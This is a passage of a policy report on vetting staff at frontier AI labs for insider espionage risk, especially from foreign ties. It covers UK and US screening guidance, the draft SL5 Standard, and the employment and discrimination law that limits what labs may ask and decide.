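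NPSA's *Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023) sets out how managers can decide which level each post needs. They imagine what an insider could do with the role's access, under five suggested headings: disclosing sensitive information, corrupting a process such as payments, letting outsiders in, physical sabotage and electronic sabotage. Managers score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, record their assumptions, and plot the scores on a grid.

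Suppose a lab scores the risk of an engineer copying the model weights at 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and the risk of a recruiter leaking the staff directory at 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact. NPSA recommends putting very high-impact risks among the top priorities, so the lab should deal with the engineer's access first, even though the directory leak is more likely. It might then apply the high level of checks to everyone who can access the weights.

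NPSA lists four factors for judging likelihood: whether the organisation is a realistic target, whether others in its sector have suffered similar attacks, how good its security culture and defences are, and whether staff have the skill and access to carry out the act. The birthplace of the person in the role is not one of them. A lab could add foreign ties as a factor, but it would first have to identify which jobs are dangerous whoever holds them.

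Even the high level of screening can catch only some insiders, because most seem to develop malicious intent after they join. NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014) reports a study in which three-quarters of insider acts were by employees who had no malicious intent when hired. Many had worked for their organisation for years. The study is old and, like the court records, covers only insiders who were discovered, but its result is consistent with the cases at Google and Twitter.

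NPSA's response to this problem is largely ordinary management. It wants line managers to notice when someone becomes disaffected, and it recommends a confidential way to report worries, limits on access, monitoring, and proper procedures when people leave. It also warns that no single indicator is likely to identify an insider reliably, and that excessive security can damage trust between staff and employer. A lab manager who followed the recommendations but forgot these warnings could easily alienate the foreign researchers whose loyalty the lab depends on.

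### Trusted Research

BPSS checks whether a person's account of herself is true, but it covers very little about whom she works with. The Trusted Research guidance, which NPSA's predecessor and the National Cyber Security Centre launched in 2019, addresses those relationships. It helps universities decide whether a collaboration with a foreign partner is safe and how to protect the work if it goes ahead.

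Under the guidance, researchers should find out who a partner is, who funds it and whether it has links to a foreign military or police force. They should also consider whether someone could use the results for weapons or repression, whether export rules apply, and who will own the findings. Researchers should declare conflicts of interest, such as a second post or a grant from abroad. If one project is sensitive and another has a foreign sponsor, the university may need to keep the two apart, both in its buildings and on its computers.

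Companion guidance for industry covers similar questions for companies that do research with universities. A lab that sponsors a doctoral project, for instance, should ask who else funds the supervisor's group and who can see the shared data. The guidance matters to AI companies because many of their researchers have university co-authors.

Universities can take hard cases to the Research Collaboration Advice Team, which the government set up in 2021 and is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its advisers help institutions understand the risks of a partner or project and find the right part of government for questions about export licences, but the institution still makes the decision. The team serves research institutions, so a private lab worried about one applicant would probably do better to approach NPSA.

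Assessments under Trusted Research mostly concern relationships and projects, so two scientists with the same passport can get different results. This is fairer than a rule based on nationality, but it leaves a lot to judgement. A nervous department could satisfy every question by dropping all its Chinese partners. A scholar from China, whose old classmates naturally work at Chinese universities, may have to explain many more contacts than a British colleague, even if none is improper. The government answers such objections by saying that the guidance is meant to protect international collaboration, which it regards as vital to British research, but whether Chinese scholars experience it that way depends on the people who apply it.

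### Five years in Beijing

Suppose a Chinese researcher worked in a university laboratory in Beijing from January 2020 to December 2024, then spent two years at a Canadian university. In January 2027 he accepts a provisional offer from a lab in London. He has done nothing wrong, but a Chinese camera company paid for part of his work in Beijing, and he still helps supervise a student there.

The baseline check covers the three years since January 2024, so it includes only the last of the applicant's five years in China. The London lab might confirm that year with a reference from the Beijing university and the next two with a phone call to Canada. If he had applied a year later, the check would have gone back only to January 2025, and the standard would not have required the lab to ask about his work in China.

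Trusted Research is meant for collaborations, so nothing in it obliges the lab to question a new recruit. But the lab can borrow its questions, and they produce quite different information:

| What the lab wants to know | Baseline check | Trusted Research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Is he who he claims to be? | Yes, if his documents are honest | No |
| Was he in Beijing in 2024? | Yes, on at least one document | Only in passing |
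| What did he do from 2020 to 2023? | Not required | Partly, through past projects and partners |
| Who paid for his research? | No | Yes, if he says so or his papers name the company |
| Does he still have a role in Beijing? | Perhaps, if it counts as a second job | Yes, if he declares it |
| Has an intelligence service approached him? | No | No |

The lab could easily fill the gaps in the second column. Three years is a minimum, and the standard allows employers to add their own checks, so the lab could ask for evidence of all five years. It would then rely on the Chinese records described earlier, with all their weaknesses.

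The answers in the third column depend largely on how candid he is and on what is publicly known about the organisations he names. The lab can look up a camera company fairly easily, and might learn that it sells to the Chinese police. That would be a reason to ask what he built for the company, but weak evidence of his loyalties, since junior researchers seldom choose who funds their laboratory.

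The most useful discovery is that the researcher supervises a student in Beijing, because the lab can do something about it. The lab could ask him to hand the supervision to someone else, or let him continue if the student's topic is unrelated to his new job and he agrees not to discuss that job. The baseline check might never have revealed this.

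## Assessing foreign ties and outside pressure

After checking what it can of a candidate's past, a lab still has to judge whether her ties abroad might lead her to betray it, either because she wants to help someone there or because someone there could hurt people she loves. She can give up some professional ties, for example by passing supervision of a student in Beijing to a colleague, but she can't do the same with her parents. No document settles whether her ties are a risk, so an assessor has to weigh many small facts, nearly all of which could have an innocent explanation.

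Bayes' rule shows how much these facts can differ as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that among applicants who grew up in China, 90 percent of the honest ones and 95 percent of the insiders have parents living there. Learning that a candidate's parents live in Wuhan then multiplies the odds that she is an insider by only 1.06. Suppose also that 1 percent of honest applicants and 20 percent of insiders have concealed a paid contract with a foreign institution. Finding such a contract multiplies the odds by 20. If the odds started at 1 to 499, as in the earlier example, they are now about 1 to 25. She is still probably not a spy, but the lab could reasonably keep her away from the weights just because she concealed the contract.

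### What an assessor looks at

An assessor usually starts with a questionnaire. Within the limits of employment law, a lab can ask everyone who will hold a sensitive post about past employers and funders, outside jobs, foreign income, travel, and close relatives who work for a foreign government. The lab can compare each person's answers with other evidence now and with the answers they give two years later.

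The assessor should ask the candidate specific questions, such as who approved her projects and why she left, and should be slow to read nervousness as guilt. Someone who grew up in a country where being questioned by a security officer can end a career may be guarded even with a friendly interviewer.

Research in public sources works best in the original language. A search for the candidate's name in Chinese characters may turn up a patent, a grant list or a university news item that an English search would miss. The person reading the results has to know the country as well as the language. Many ordinary Chinese companies have a Communist Party committee, and university press offices describe all sorts of research as serving the nation, so a routine announcement can look sinister to someone relying on machine translation.

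| Evidence | Innocent reading | Worrying reading | What could help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questionnaire omits a short job | She forgot it or thought it too minor | The employer did military work | Older CVs; asking her again before accusing her |
| Vague interview answers | She owes her old employer confidentiality | She has learned a false account | Details that a former colleague can confirm |
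| A Chinese web page praises her service to the state | Standard publicity | She had a real role in a state project | Dates, grant numbers and co-workers |
| Her old employer sells to the army | She worked on an unrelated product | She built military systems | Her team, patents and papers |
| A talent-programme contract | A relocation grant that has ended | A continuing, secret duty to share work | The contract itself |
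| A large payment from abroad | Her parents sold a flat | Someone is paying for information | Sale or bank documents |
| Frequent trips to China | Family visits | Meetings that she has hidden | Who paid and whom she met |
| Close relatives in China | An ordinary family | Officials have already mentioned them to her | Asking her, in confidence |

Talent-programme contracts are worth reading closely because their terms vary widely. Some offer little more than moving costs and a research budget. Others require a researcher to keep working for a Chinese host while employed elsewhere, or to give the host the rights to inventions. A candidate who denies having signed a contract is much more concerning than one who hands over an expired one.

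An employer's military links are weaker evidence about its staff than they may seem. Several American AI companies also have defence contracts, but this doesn't mean that every engineer at those companies works for the Pentagon.

### Substantive contacts

Section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military technology, contains a useful list of risky ties. The section, set out in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, covers foreign companies that lawfully receive American defence articles and want to share them with employees of other nationalities. It might apply to a British aerospace firm with a Chinese-born engineer. It does not govern hiring at an American AI lab, but Just Security recommends it as a model.

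The foreign company can rely on a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise it must have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and must screen for substantive contacts with countries under American arms restrictions. These contacts include:

- regular travel to such a country, or a home there
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- business relationships with people from there
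- a salary or other continuing payment from there
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it
- any other act that suggests a risk of diversion, meaning that the technology would go somewhere the licence doesn't allow.

The company must keep its screening records for five years. When the State Department created the exemption, it also required employers to make "an affirmative decision to allow access" (Federal Register, 2011), so a company can't treat an empty file as approval.

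Under the section, nationality alone does not bar anyone. The State Department has proposed deleting the phrase that says this, but says the purpose of vetting would stay the same, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*. The phrase was still in the regulation in June 2026.

The rule protects Chinese and Iranian employees less than it seems to. If an employee has substantive contacts with people from China, Iran or certain other countries, the company must presume a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. Read literally, "continuing contact" with nationals of those countries includes a weekly call to one's mother, so the presumption would apply to almost every researcher who grew up in China. A lab that borrows the rule's list of contacts should drop the presumption and count only contacts through which its technology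 might plausibly leak, so that it doesn't end up screening by nationality.

### The government's clearance criteria

American officials decide security clearances under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), in force since June 2017. Its 13 guidelines cover matters from drug use to the handling of secrets, and officials must weigh favourable facts as well as unfavourable ones. The three guidelines most relevant to foreign ties and outside pressure are condensed below from the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*.

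| Guideline | Facts that may count against a person | Facts that may count in the person's favour |
|---|---|---|
| B: foreign influence | Foreign contacts that create a heightened risk of pressure; large business or property interests abroad; failure to disclose a foreign tie | The relatives' positions or country make a conflict unlikely; deep, long-standing ties to the United States; only casual contact; prompt reporting of approaches and threats |
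| C: foreign preference | Taking a foreign government or military post; acquiring another citizenship; hiding a foreign passport | Citizenship came from birth or parents; an agency approved the activity; the country poses little risk |
| F: financial considerations | Unpaid debts; fraud; hidden gambling losses; unexplained wealth | Illness, divorce or job loss caused the debts and the person acted responsibly; a repayment plan; a lawful source for the money |

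A foreign relative is a concern under Guideline B only if the contact creates a heightened risk, which depends on who the relative is and which government could pressure them. The only major change from the 2005 version was to Guideline C, according to ClearanceJobs (2017). Officials could previously count a person's use of foreign citizenship rights against them. They now need evidence of concealment or of a conflict with American interests.

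A lab would have to adapt both of the other guidelines. Many of its staff are not Americans and have no duty to prefer the United States, so it should look for conflicts with their duty to the company, such as a second job at a rival. Unexplained wealth is a poor signal at a company whose engineers may own stock worth millions, although the lab knows what it has paid them.

Suppose the candidate with eight years in China has just arrived in California from Singapore. She rings her retired parents in Wuhan every week and owns half of their flat. The flat is probably too ordinary to give anyone leverage over her, and her parents' lack of any official role also helps. But weekly calls are not casual contact, China is known to seek American secrets, and she has no long-standing American ties. SEAD-4 also requires officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Thin records always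 leave some doubt, so a lab that adopted the whole directive might refuse nearly everyone like her.

Some applicants with foreign ties are granted access and others are refused. A judge granted access to someone with ties to Afghanistan (Department of Defense, 2017). Another applicant also succeeded after officials raised concerns about foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities (Department of Defense, 2019). Two administrative judges refused clearances in 2026 because of foreign influence, even though foreign preference was not an obstacle. Foreman (2026) found no disqualifying foreign preference in a February case, and Harvey (2026) accepted the applicant's answer on foreign preference in a June case.

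Four cases can't show how often people with foreign ties succeed, but they do show how slow a contested decision can be. Both of the 2026 applicants waited more than two years after applying. A lab will want to decide faster, but it should still give candidates a written statement of reasons, as both applicants received, because a candidate who doesn't know the lab's concerns can't correct a mistake.

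### The five levels of the SL5 Standard

Security Level 5 (SL5) is a level of protection meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, is working out how AI labs could reach it. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is dated March 2026 and was released in May. The standard would have a lab assign every position one of five sensitivity levels (SenL) based on its access to the most capable models and critical systems. SenL-1 is ordinary company access, and SenL-5 is for the people who look after the model weights.

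| Level | Main checks and obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Background questionnaire, baseline checks, standard non-disclosure agreement; new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | The same kind of agreement, with periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel, and acceptance that critical operations need two people's approval |
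| SenL-5 | Adds custody rules, restrictions after leaving and the most intensive monitoring; new screening every 13 months |

Everyone, even at SenL-1, would complete a private version of the SF-86, the government's security clearance questionnaire. Just Security's plan to reserve such a questionnaire for the few most sensitive jobs seems better, because an office manager with no access to models would otherwise give up a lot of privacy for very little security.

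A lab could let someone start before her vetting is complete, but this provisional access requires compensating controls (extra safeguards that limit what she can do in the meantime). The draft leaves the details to a separate framework document. An escort is one plausible safeguard, since everyone below SenL-5 would already need one in the most secure areas.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later working version of the screening rule, describes two proposed routes to vetting at the highest levels. In the first, the government investigates and adjudicates under its existing powers. This would give the strongest assurance, but it depends on the government's willingness and perhaps on a new law. In the second, labs run the five-level system themselves, preferably with some information from the government. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme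 that would include personnel security.

Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether private vetting can be good enough. They are planning for adversaries with budgets of up to $1 billion, who could presumably afford to supply a candidate with a flawless history. They are also unsure whether labs can monitor staff closely enough under the laws of states such as California and Illinois.

For labs that hire worldwide, the most serious gap in the draft is that it does not settle what would count as equivalent screening for non-US citizens or overseas offices. Screeners can check an American's questionnaire against US court and credit records, but the draft has no substitute yet for candidates whose records are in another country, such as China for someone from Wuhan. Such candidates are common in this industry.

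### What labs are known to do

Most of what the public knows about the labs' vetting comes from anonymous sources. In June 2024 the Financial Times, citing several people directly involved, reported that Google, OpenAI and others had tightened their screening of staff and recruits because of fears about Chinese espionage. In July 2025 it cited people close to OpenAI in reporting that the company had overhauled its security and was vetting staff more strictly. These accounts are plausible, but they don't show what the labs ask or whom they reject.

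The statements on the record, such as Anthropic's claim that its vetting is strict and Jacob Coxon's complaint that there is little of it, are even less specific. The labs' security staff have thought about more demanding systems. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief by name for their contributions. But they add that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse the whole draft, and nothing in it shows that either company uses the five levels. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the organisation that runs the task force says current best practice at frontier labs does not reach SL5.

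### The government's offer of help

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026. Section 4(c) gave the defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days to develop their partnerships with willing AI companies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) states that these partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence and stronger security for data centres. Help with vetting was therefore optional, and the agencies could have met the deadline without providing it.

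The 120 days ended on October 3, and the agencies do not appear to have announced any vetting programme since. Section 4(c) doesn't require them to publish anything, so an arrangement could exist without public knowledge, but labs outside it can't plan their hiring around it.

The memorandum also doesn't define help with vetting. It could mean training a lab's assessors, checking a name against intelligence files, or carrying out a full investigation. In the candidate's case, a check on her former employers might be the most useful. In 2022 a staffing agency paid her contributions without naming its client, and an intelligence agency might be able to identify the client.

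*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, proposes a more modest form of help, in which the National Security Agency's AI Security Center would give labs intelligence they could act on about insider threats. For example, if officials learned that a foreign intelligence service was posing as a recruitment firm, they could warn every lab without opening a file on any employee.

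Advice about a named person is riskier. Just Security suggests that agencies send only a recommendation. That would protect their sources, but the lab could not tell whether the recommendation was based on a serious intelligence report or on confusion with someone of the same name. Before accepting such advice, a lab should ask how confident the agency is and who will review a disputed case.

### Relatives within a government's reach

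Some governments use relatives to put pressure on people abroad. At a trial in Brooklyn in 2023, US prosecutors said people working for the Chinese government had flown a man's elderly father to New Jersey to press the man to return to China. They weren't after an employer's files, but an official who wanted model weights could use the same method. Nobody seems to have published a count of AI researchers pressured this way by a government.

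Most people with family in China or Iran never betray an employer. Some will never face pressure, and others will refuse or report it.

A lab could refuse to hire anyone with close family within such a government's reach. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that 300 of its current staff have such relatives and that foreign officials will pressure three of them over five years. This policy would have kept out all three, along with 297 people whom nobody would have pressured, and the foreign government could still try to bribe someone else.

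Suppose instead that the lab employs all 300 and offers a confidential way to report pressure. If researchers know that reporting pressure will end their careers, perhaps none of the three comes forward. If the lab promises to protect their jobs and pay, perhaps two do. One person is then under pressure without the lab's knowledge, which is a real danger, but the lab has kept 300 researchers.

Even under SEAD-4, promptly reporting a threat as required counts in an employee's favor under Guideline B, but signs that a foreign government is trying to make her vulnerable can count against her. A frightened employee might reasonably wonder which provision will decide her case. A lab can adopt a simpler rule that nobody loses a job or pay for reporting pressure promptly and honestly.

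An employee whose family is being threatened needs more than a telephone number to call. The lab can offer her a lawyer, time off and, if she agrees, contact with the FBI or MI5. It can also move her to work that doesn't involve model weights, at the same pay and with her consent where possible. She can then truthfully tell whoever is threatening her family that she no longer has access. This support may not be enough, because the lab can't protect an employee's retired parents in Wuhan, and some people will be too afraid for their parents to tell anyone.

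For most jobs, a reporting channel with this kind of support is clearly better than turning candidates away. The choice is harder for the few people who look after the weights, because a single theft could be irreversible. If officials have already threatened a candidate's family, a lab could reasonably give her a different job, at least for a time. If she merely has parents in Wuhan, requiring a second person to approve every transfer of weights would reduce the risk and burden her much less than reassignment.

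### Checks after hiring

The British finding that most insiders turned against their employers after joining is a strong reason to repeat checks, but it doesn't show that repeated checks work. No one seems to have published a comparison of similar companies with and without them.

Timing limits what periodic checks can catch. Linwei Ding's thefts lasted about 11 months. If the lab's screening date had been random, a check every 13 months would have fallen within that period about 85 percent of the time, and one every 18 months about 61 percent of the time. A check within the period would have come halfway through it on average, and would still have had to reveal something. The recordings that prosecutors attribute to Abdulrahman Alfozan cover three weeks, and a check every 13 months would have had about a 5 percent chance of falling within them.

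A lab therefore also needs to hear about changes as they happen, such as a new company, an offer from a foreign government or a worrying call from home. The US government's security guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, cites "compelling evidence" that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often come before some types of insider crime. Most disgruntled employees steal nothing, so these signs are a better reason for a manager to talk to the employee than for a security team to investigate.

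The UK Government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021) describes "aftercare" for vetted staff in industry as more than filling in annual forms, and includes welfare procedures alongside monitoring and discipline. An employee is more likely to tell her manager that a stranger has called about her parents if that manager has already helped her through a divorce or a visa problem.

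## What employment law allows a lab to ask and decide

An American or British lab may reject a candidate for hiding a paid contract with a foreign university, but not for being born in Wuhan. The law is less simple when the reason is her Chinese citizenship or her temporary visa. Security rules often fail to distinguish between these four reasons.

*National origin* is the country where a person was born or her ancestors came from. *Citizenship*, unlike national origin, can change, as when a candidate naturalises. *Immigration status* is a foreign national's permission to live and work in a country, such as an H-1B or a green card. *Individual conduct* is what the candidate has done, including the jobs she took, the contracts she signed and whether she told the truth about them. Employers have more freedom to act on conduct than on the other three.

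### National origin and the security exception

The main American law against job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its central provision, *Unlawful employment practices* in the U.S. Code, bars employers from refusing to hire people, or giving them worse pay or conditions, because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Title VII protects foreign nationals working in the United States as well as Americans.

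Title VII has a national-security exception, but a lab can seldom use it. The exception applies only if holding the job or entering the premises is subject to a national-security requirement, the requirement comes from a security programme based on a federal statute or an executive order, and the person has failed to meet it (U.S. Code, 1995). The matching regulation, in FindLaw's *The national security exception* (2025), refers back to those conditions and adds no others. A lab can therefore refuse someone who cannot get the clearance that a classified contract requires. The exception doesn't cover a rule that the lab writes itself for staff who handle model weights, however valuable the weights are.

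### Citizenship and immigration status

Title VII does not mention citizenship. In 1969 Farah Manufacturing in San Antonio, Texas, refused to hire Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen with US permanent residence, as a seamstress because it hired only US citizens. The Supreme Court ruled for the company in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), holding that "national origin" does not include citizenship. More than 96 percent of the San Antonio workers had Mexican ancestry, so Farah was not keeping out people of Mexican origin. But the Court added that a citizenship rule is unlawful if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. An employer could not, for example, hire foreign citizens of Anglo-Saxon background and refuse those of Mexican ancestry.

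In 1986, Congress passed section 1324b of the immigration law (*Unfair immigration-related employment practices* in the U.S. Code), which forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring, recruiting and firing. It protects only US citizens, US nationals, refugees, people granted asylum and recent permanent residents, according to the Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision*. Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible.

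The citizenship-status rule does not protect people on H-1B or student visas. A lab can therefore decline to hire anyone who needs a visa without breaching the rule, even though that policy would exclude far more researchers than a ban on one nationality. The rule also has an exception for discrimination that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires.

Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, may protect some of the people whom section 1324b leaves out. It gives everyone the same right to make contracts, including employment contracts, as white citizens have. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that it covers discrimination based on ancestry, so an applicant whom a lab rejected for being ethnically Chinese could sue under it. She would not have to go to a government agency first, and her damages would have no statutory cap. Title VII, by contrast, limits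 compensatory and punitive damages to $300,000 per person, even against the largest employers.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether section 1981 also bars private employers from discriminating by citizenship. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held in 1987 that it does not, and the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in 1998 that it does. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed a naturalised American to sue Meta for allegedly preferring visa holders. A San Francisco lab should assume that a foreign citizen could sue it for preferring Americans.

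### Export rules are not hiring rules

Employers often get into trouble by treating export-control law as a reason to hire only citizens. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under US Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024), a law firm's client alert, describes continuing federal investigations of companies that did this. Export rules may require a licence before certain foreign nationals see controlled technology, but they do not govern whom a company hires.

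The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) revises guidance the department published in April 2023. The revised version advises employers to ask about citizenship or immigration status for export purposes only when the job involves controlled items, and to explain why they are asking. They should not advertise such jobs as open to citizens only. Export rules treat permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum like citizens.

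The department also wants employers to keep this check separate from Form I-9, which records a new hire's permission to work. Workers may choose which of the accepted documents to show for the I-9. An employer that demands a particular document for export reasons during the same process takes away that choice and may unintentionally break the law.

The Justice Department said that from July 2019 to May 2021, General Motors combined its export-control check with its check of permission to work, and required unnecessary documents from newly hired non-citizens. It said the company also made permanent residents show an unexpired foreign passport until at least September 2021, although their green cards already entitled them to see the controlled items. *General Motors settles DoJ claims of immigration-related bias* (van der Luit-Drummond, 2023) reports that the company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000,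 separate the checks and drop the passport demand, without admitting wrongdoing.

The SpaceX case was larger and ended without settling whether the company had broken the law. In August 2023 the Justice Department accused SpaceX of discouraging and rejecting refugees and people granted asylum between 2018 and 2022, while wrongly claiming that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green card holders. The jobs included cooks and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers. SpaceX denied wrongdoing. It won an injunction by arguing that the system of administrative judges hearing the case was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025).

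The case was still on hold when the second Trump administration asked to drop it. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint on February 24, 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* (2025). Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025) explains that the dismissal was "with prejudice", which stops the government from bringing the same charges again. No judge ruled on whether SpaceX had broken the law, so a lab cannot cite the outcome as permission to exclude refugees.

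### Whom the government now protects

Since 2025 the Justice Department has used section 1324b mainly against companies it accuses of preferring visa holders to Americans. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, called protecting American workers from such preferences a "top priority" in a department statement.

This campaign reached a frontier lab in August 2026, when OpenAI and a subsidiary agreed to a $3.2 million settlement. The dispute concerned PERM, the process in which an employer advertises a job to show that it cannot find a qualified American before sponsoring a foreign worker for a green card. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, OpenAI left these jobs off its careers website, required applications by post and advertised on the radio late at night. The case involved fewer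 than ten positions. OpenAI denies the allegations, and the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* contains no admission.

The data company Cloudera settled similar claims in October for $2 million and a two-year ban from PERM, according to Hindustan Times' *US bars Cloudera from green card sponsorship for two years*. Four days later the grocery-delivery company Instacart settled for $5 million. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reports that the government also suspended eight employers, including Microsoft and Adobe, from PERM that month. None of these actions concerned security screening.

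The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has made a similar change. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, described bias against American workers as a large-scale problem, according to FBT Gibbons' *A Primer for Employers to Navigating the Trump Administration's H-1B Visa Policies*. But the commission's November 2025 guidance states that Title VII protects American-born and foreign-born workers equally, as Duane Morris' *Employment Immigration Trends Challenges 2026* (2026) notes.

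In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than others without a sufficient business reason. A lab that turned away too many foreign-born applicants would therefore probably attract less federal attention than one that seemed to favour them. It would still face a serious legal risk, because the laws remain in force and rejected applicants can sue on their own.

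### California's right to see the report

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates how employers gather information about candidates. It applies when a lab pays an outside firm for a report on a candidate's character, reputation or way of life. The lab must first tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover and who will carry it out, and get her written consent. If she ticks a box asking for a copy, the lab must send it within three business days of receiving the report. If the lab breaks these rules, she can sue for her actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater.

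Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer whose organisation, the 2430 Group, helps companies counter economic espionage, wants Congress to override ICRAA. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argued that a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with the candidate, and that the law in effect prevents companies from making one. He has a point about the danger of sharing it, because a report that lists the contradictions in a planted applicant's story would show her intelligence service what to fix next time.

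The act allows an outside firm to run foreign-influence checks if the candidate agrees to them, and most of its duties do not apply if the lab's own staff do the research. In that case, the lab must still give the candidate copies of certain public records it collects, such as court judgments, unless she has waived the right to them. If a lab orders a report because it suspects an employee of misconduct, such as stealing files, it does not have to notify the employee. The firm that writes a report can usually withhold the names of people it interviewed.

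Lyons proposes a broad federal power for technology companies to check employees for foreign influence. Just Security prefers a narrower override, limited to particular procedures and defined sensitive AI roles. Either proposal would also have to address the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which normally requires an employer to give a person a copy of an outside firm's report before rejecting her because of it. Removing only the California rule would therefore achieve little in the cases that matter most.

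If agencies sent only a recommendation, as Just Security also suggests, the lab would have no findings to copy to the candidate. It might still face a discrimination claim, because a recommendation that a company can ignore is hardly a "requirement" under Title VII's security exception. No court has ruled on this.

Candidates also need a way to correct mistakes. Suppose a screening firm finds a "Wei Zhang" on the staff list of a missile institute. An innocent candidate with that name could show in minutes that hers is written with different Chinese characters, but only if someone tells her about the match. Under the figures assumed earlier for a good check, 31 of every 32 people flagged are innocent, so secrecy would mostly harm people who could explain the match. Lyons himself says that researchers in Chinese talent programmes often don't know their sponsor works for the state, which is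 another reason to let candidates respond.

A sensible compromise would be for the lab to tell the candidate the facts that count against her, such as the institute's name and the dates, but withhold sources and the assessor's reasoning. She could then dispute the match. A planted applicant would still learn something about the lab's methods, but much less than from the full report.

### British law

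Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects citizenship more directly, because it defines "race" to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. Refusing a candidate because she is a Chinese citizen is therefore direct race discrimination, and an employer cannot defend it with a good business reason. Compensation has no upper limit.

UK law treats immigration status differently from race. In *Taiwo v Olaigbe* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that employers who mistreated migrant workers because of their vulnerable immigration status had not discriminated by race, since many foreign nationals do not share that vulnerability. A rule based on status can still be indirect discrimination if it puts some nationalities at a disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

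The national-security exception in section 192 of the act is wider than the American one. It permits anything proportionate for safeguarding national security, and it isn't limited to the government or to jobs that need a clearance. A London lab could argue that protecting model weights qualifies, but it would have to show why less drastic measures, such as limiting the researcher's access to the weights, would not be enough. Tribunals have yet to decide how the exception applies to a commercial AI company. A separate exception covers nationality and residence rules that legislation or ministers impose.

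Data-protection law limits how much a British lab can collect about a candidate. The lab needs a lawful basis, must tell the candidate what it is doing, and may gather only what its purpose requires. Consent is a weak basis because someone who wants a job can hardly refuse. The lab would normally rely on its legitimate interests instead. Parliament added national security to a list of recognised interests in 2025. Ethnic origin and political opinions get extra protection, so a question about Communist Party membership needs a stronger justification than one about a second job.

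British candidates can ask for a copy of the data a lab holds about them and have errors corrected. They cannot use this right to obtain confidential references. The lab may also withhold data where national security requires it, but it would have to justify this in each case, and having a security department is not enough.

### Five decisions

| Decision | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
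| Refuse all Chinese nationals | Probably unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful |
| Ask extra questions only of applicants born in China | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| Ask everyone in a sensitive role the same questions | Probably lawful | Probably lawful if the questions are necessary |
| Refuse someone whose degree the lab cannot verify | Probably lawful if the degree matters and the rule is the same for all | Much the same |
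| Keep someone off a project that needs an export licence | Lawful if she is a foreign person and the licence rule applies | Doubtful if only American law requires the licence |

A lab that refused all Chinese nationals might say it was acting on citizenship, which Title VII does not cover. But if it went on hiring Indian and British citizens, it would be doing what the Supreme Court warned against in *Espinoza*. It would also be turning away Chinese refugees and recent green card holders, whom section 1324b protects. A binding government rule could make the refusal lawful, because there is an exception for complying with one, but no such rule exists. Trump administration officials floated barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order, according to Just Security.

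Asking questions only of applicants born in China is, if anything, a clearer case of national origin discrimination, because birthplace is the core of national origin. Even a naturalised American who left Shanghai at age two would have to answer them. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOL announces H-1B enforcement initiative Project Firewall* describes government material that gives a similar practice as an example of discrimination, in which employers require extra application materials from US-based workers but not from foreign ones.

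If the lab hired the applicant anyway, her chance of winning a claim over the questions alone would be less certain. The Supreme Court held in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024) that an employee who challenges a transfer under Title VII needs to show only "some harm" to the terms of her employment. Courts have not settled whether a longer questionnaire counts as such harm. She may have an easier claim under British law, because the Equality Act covers the arrangements an employer makes for deciding whom to hire.

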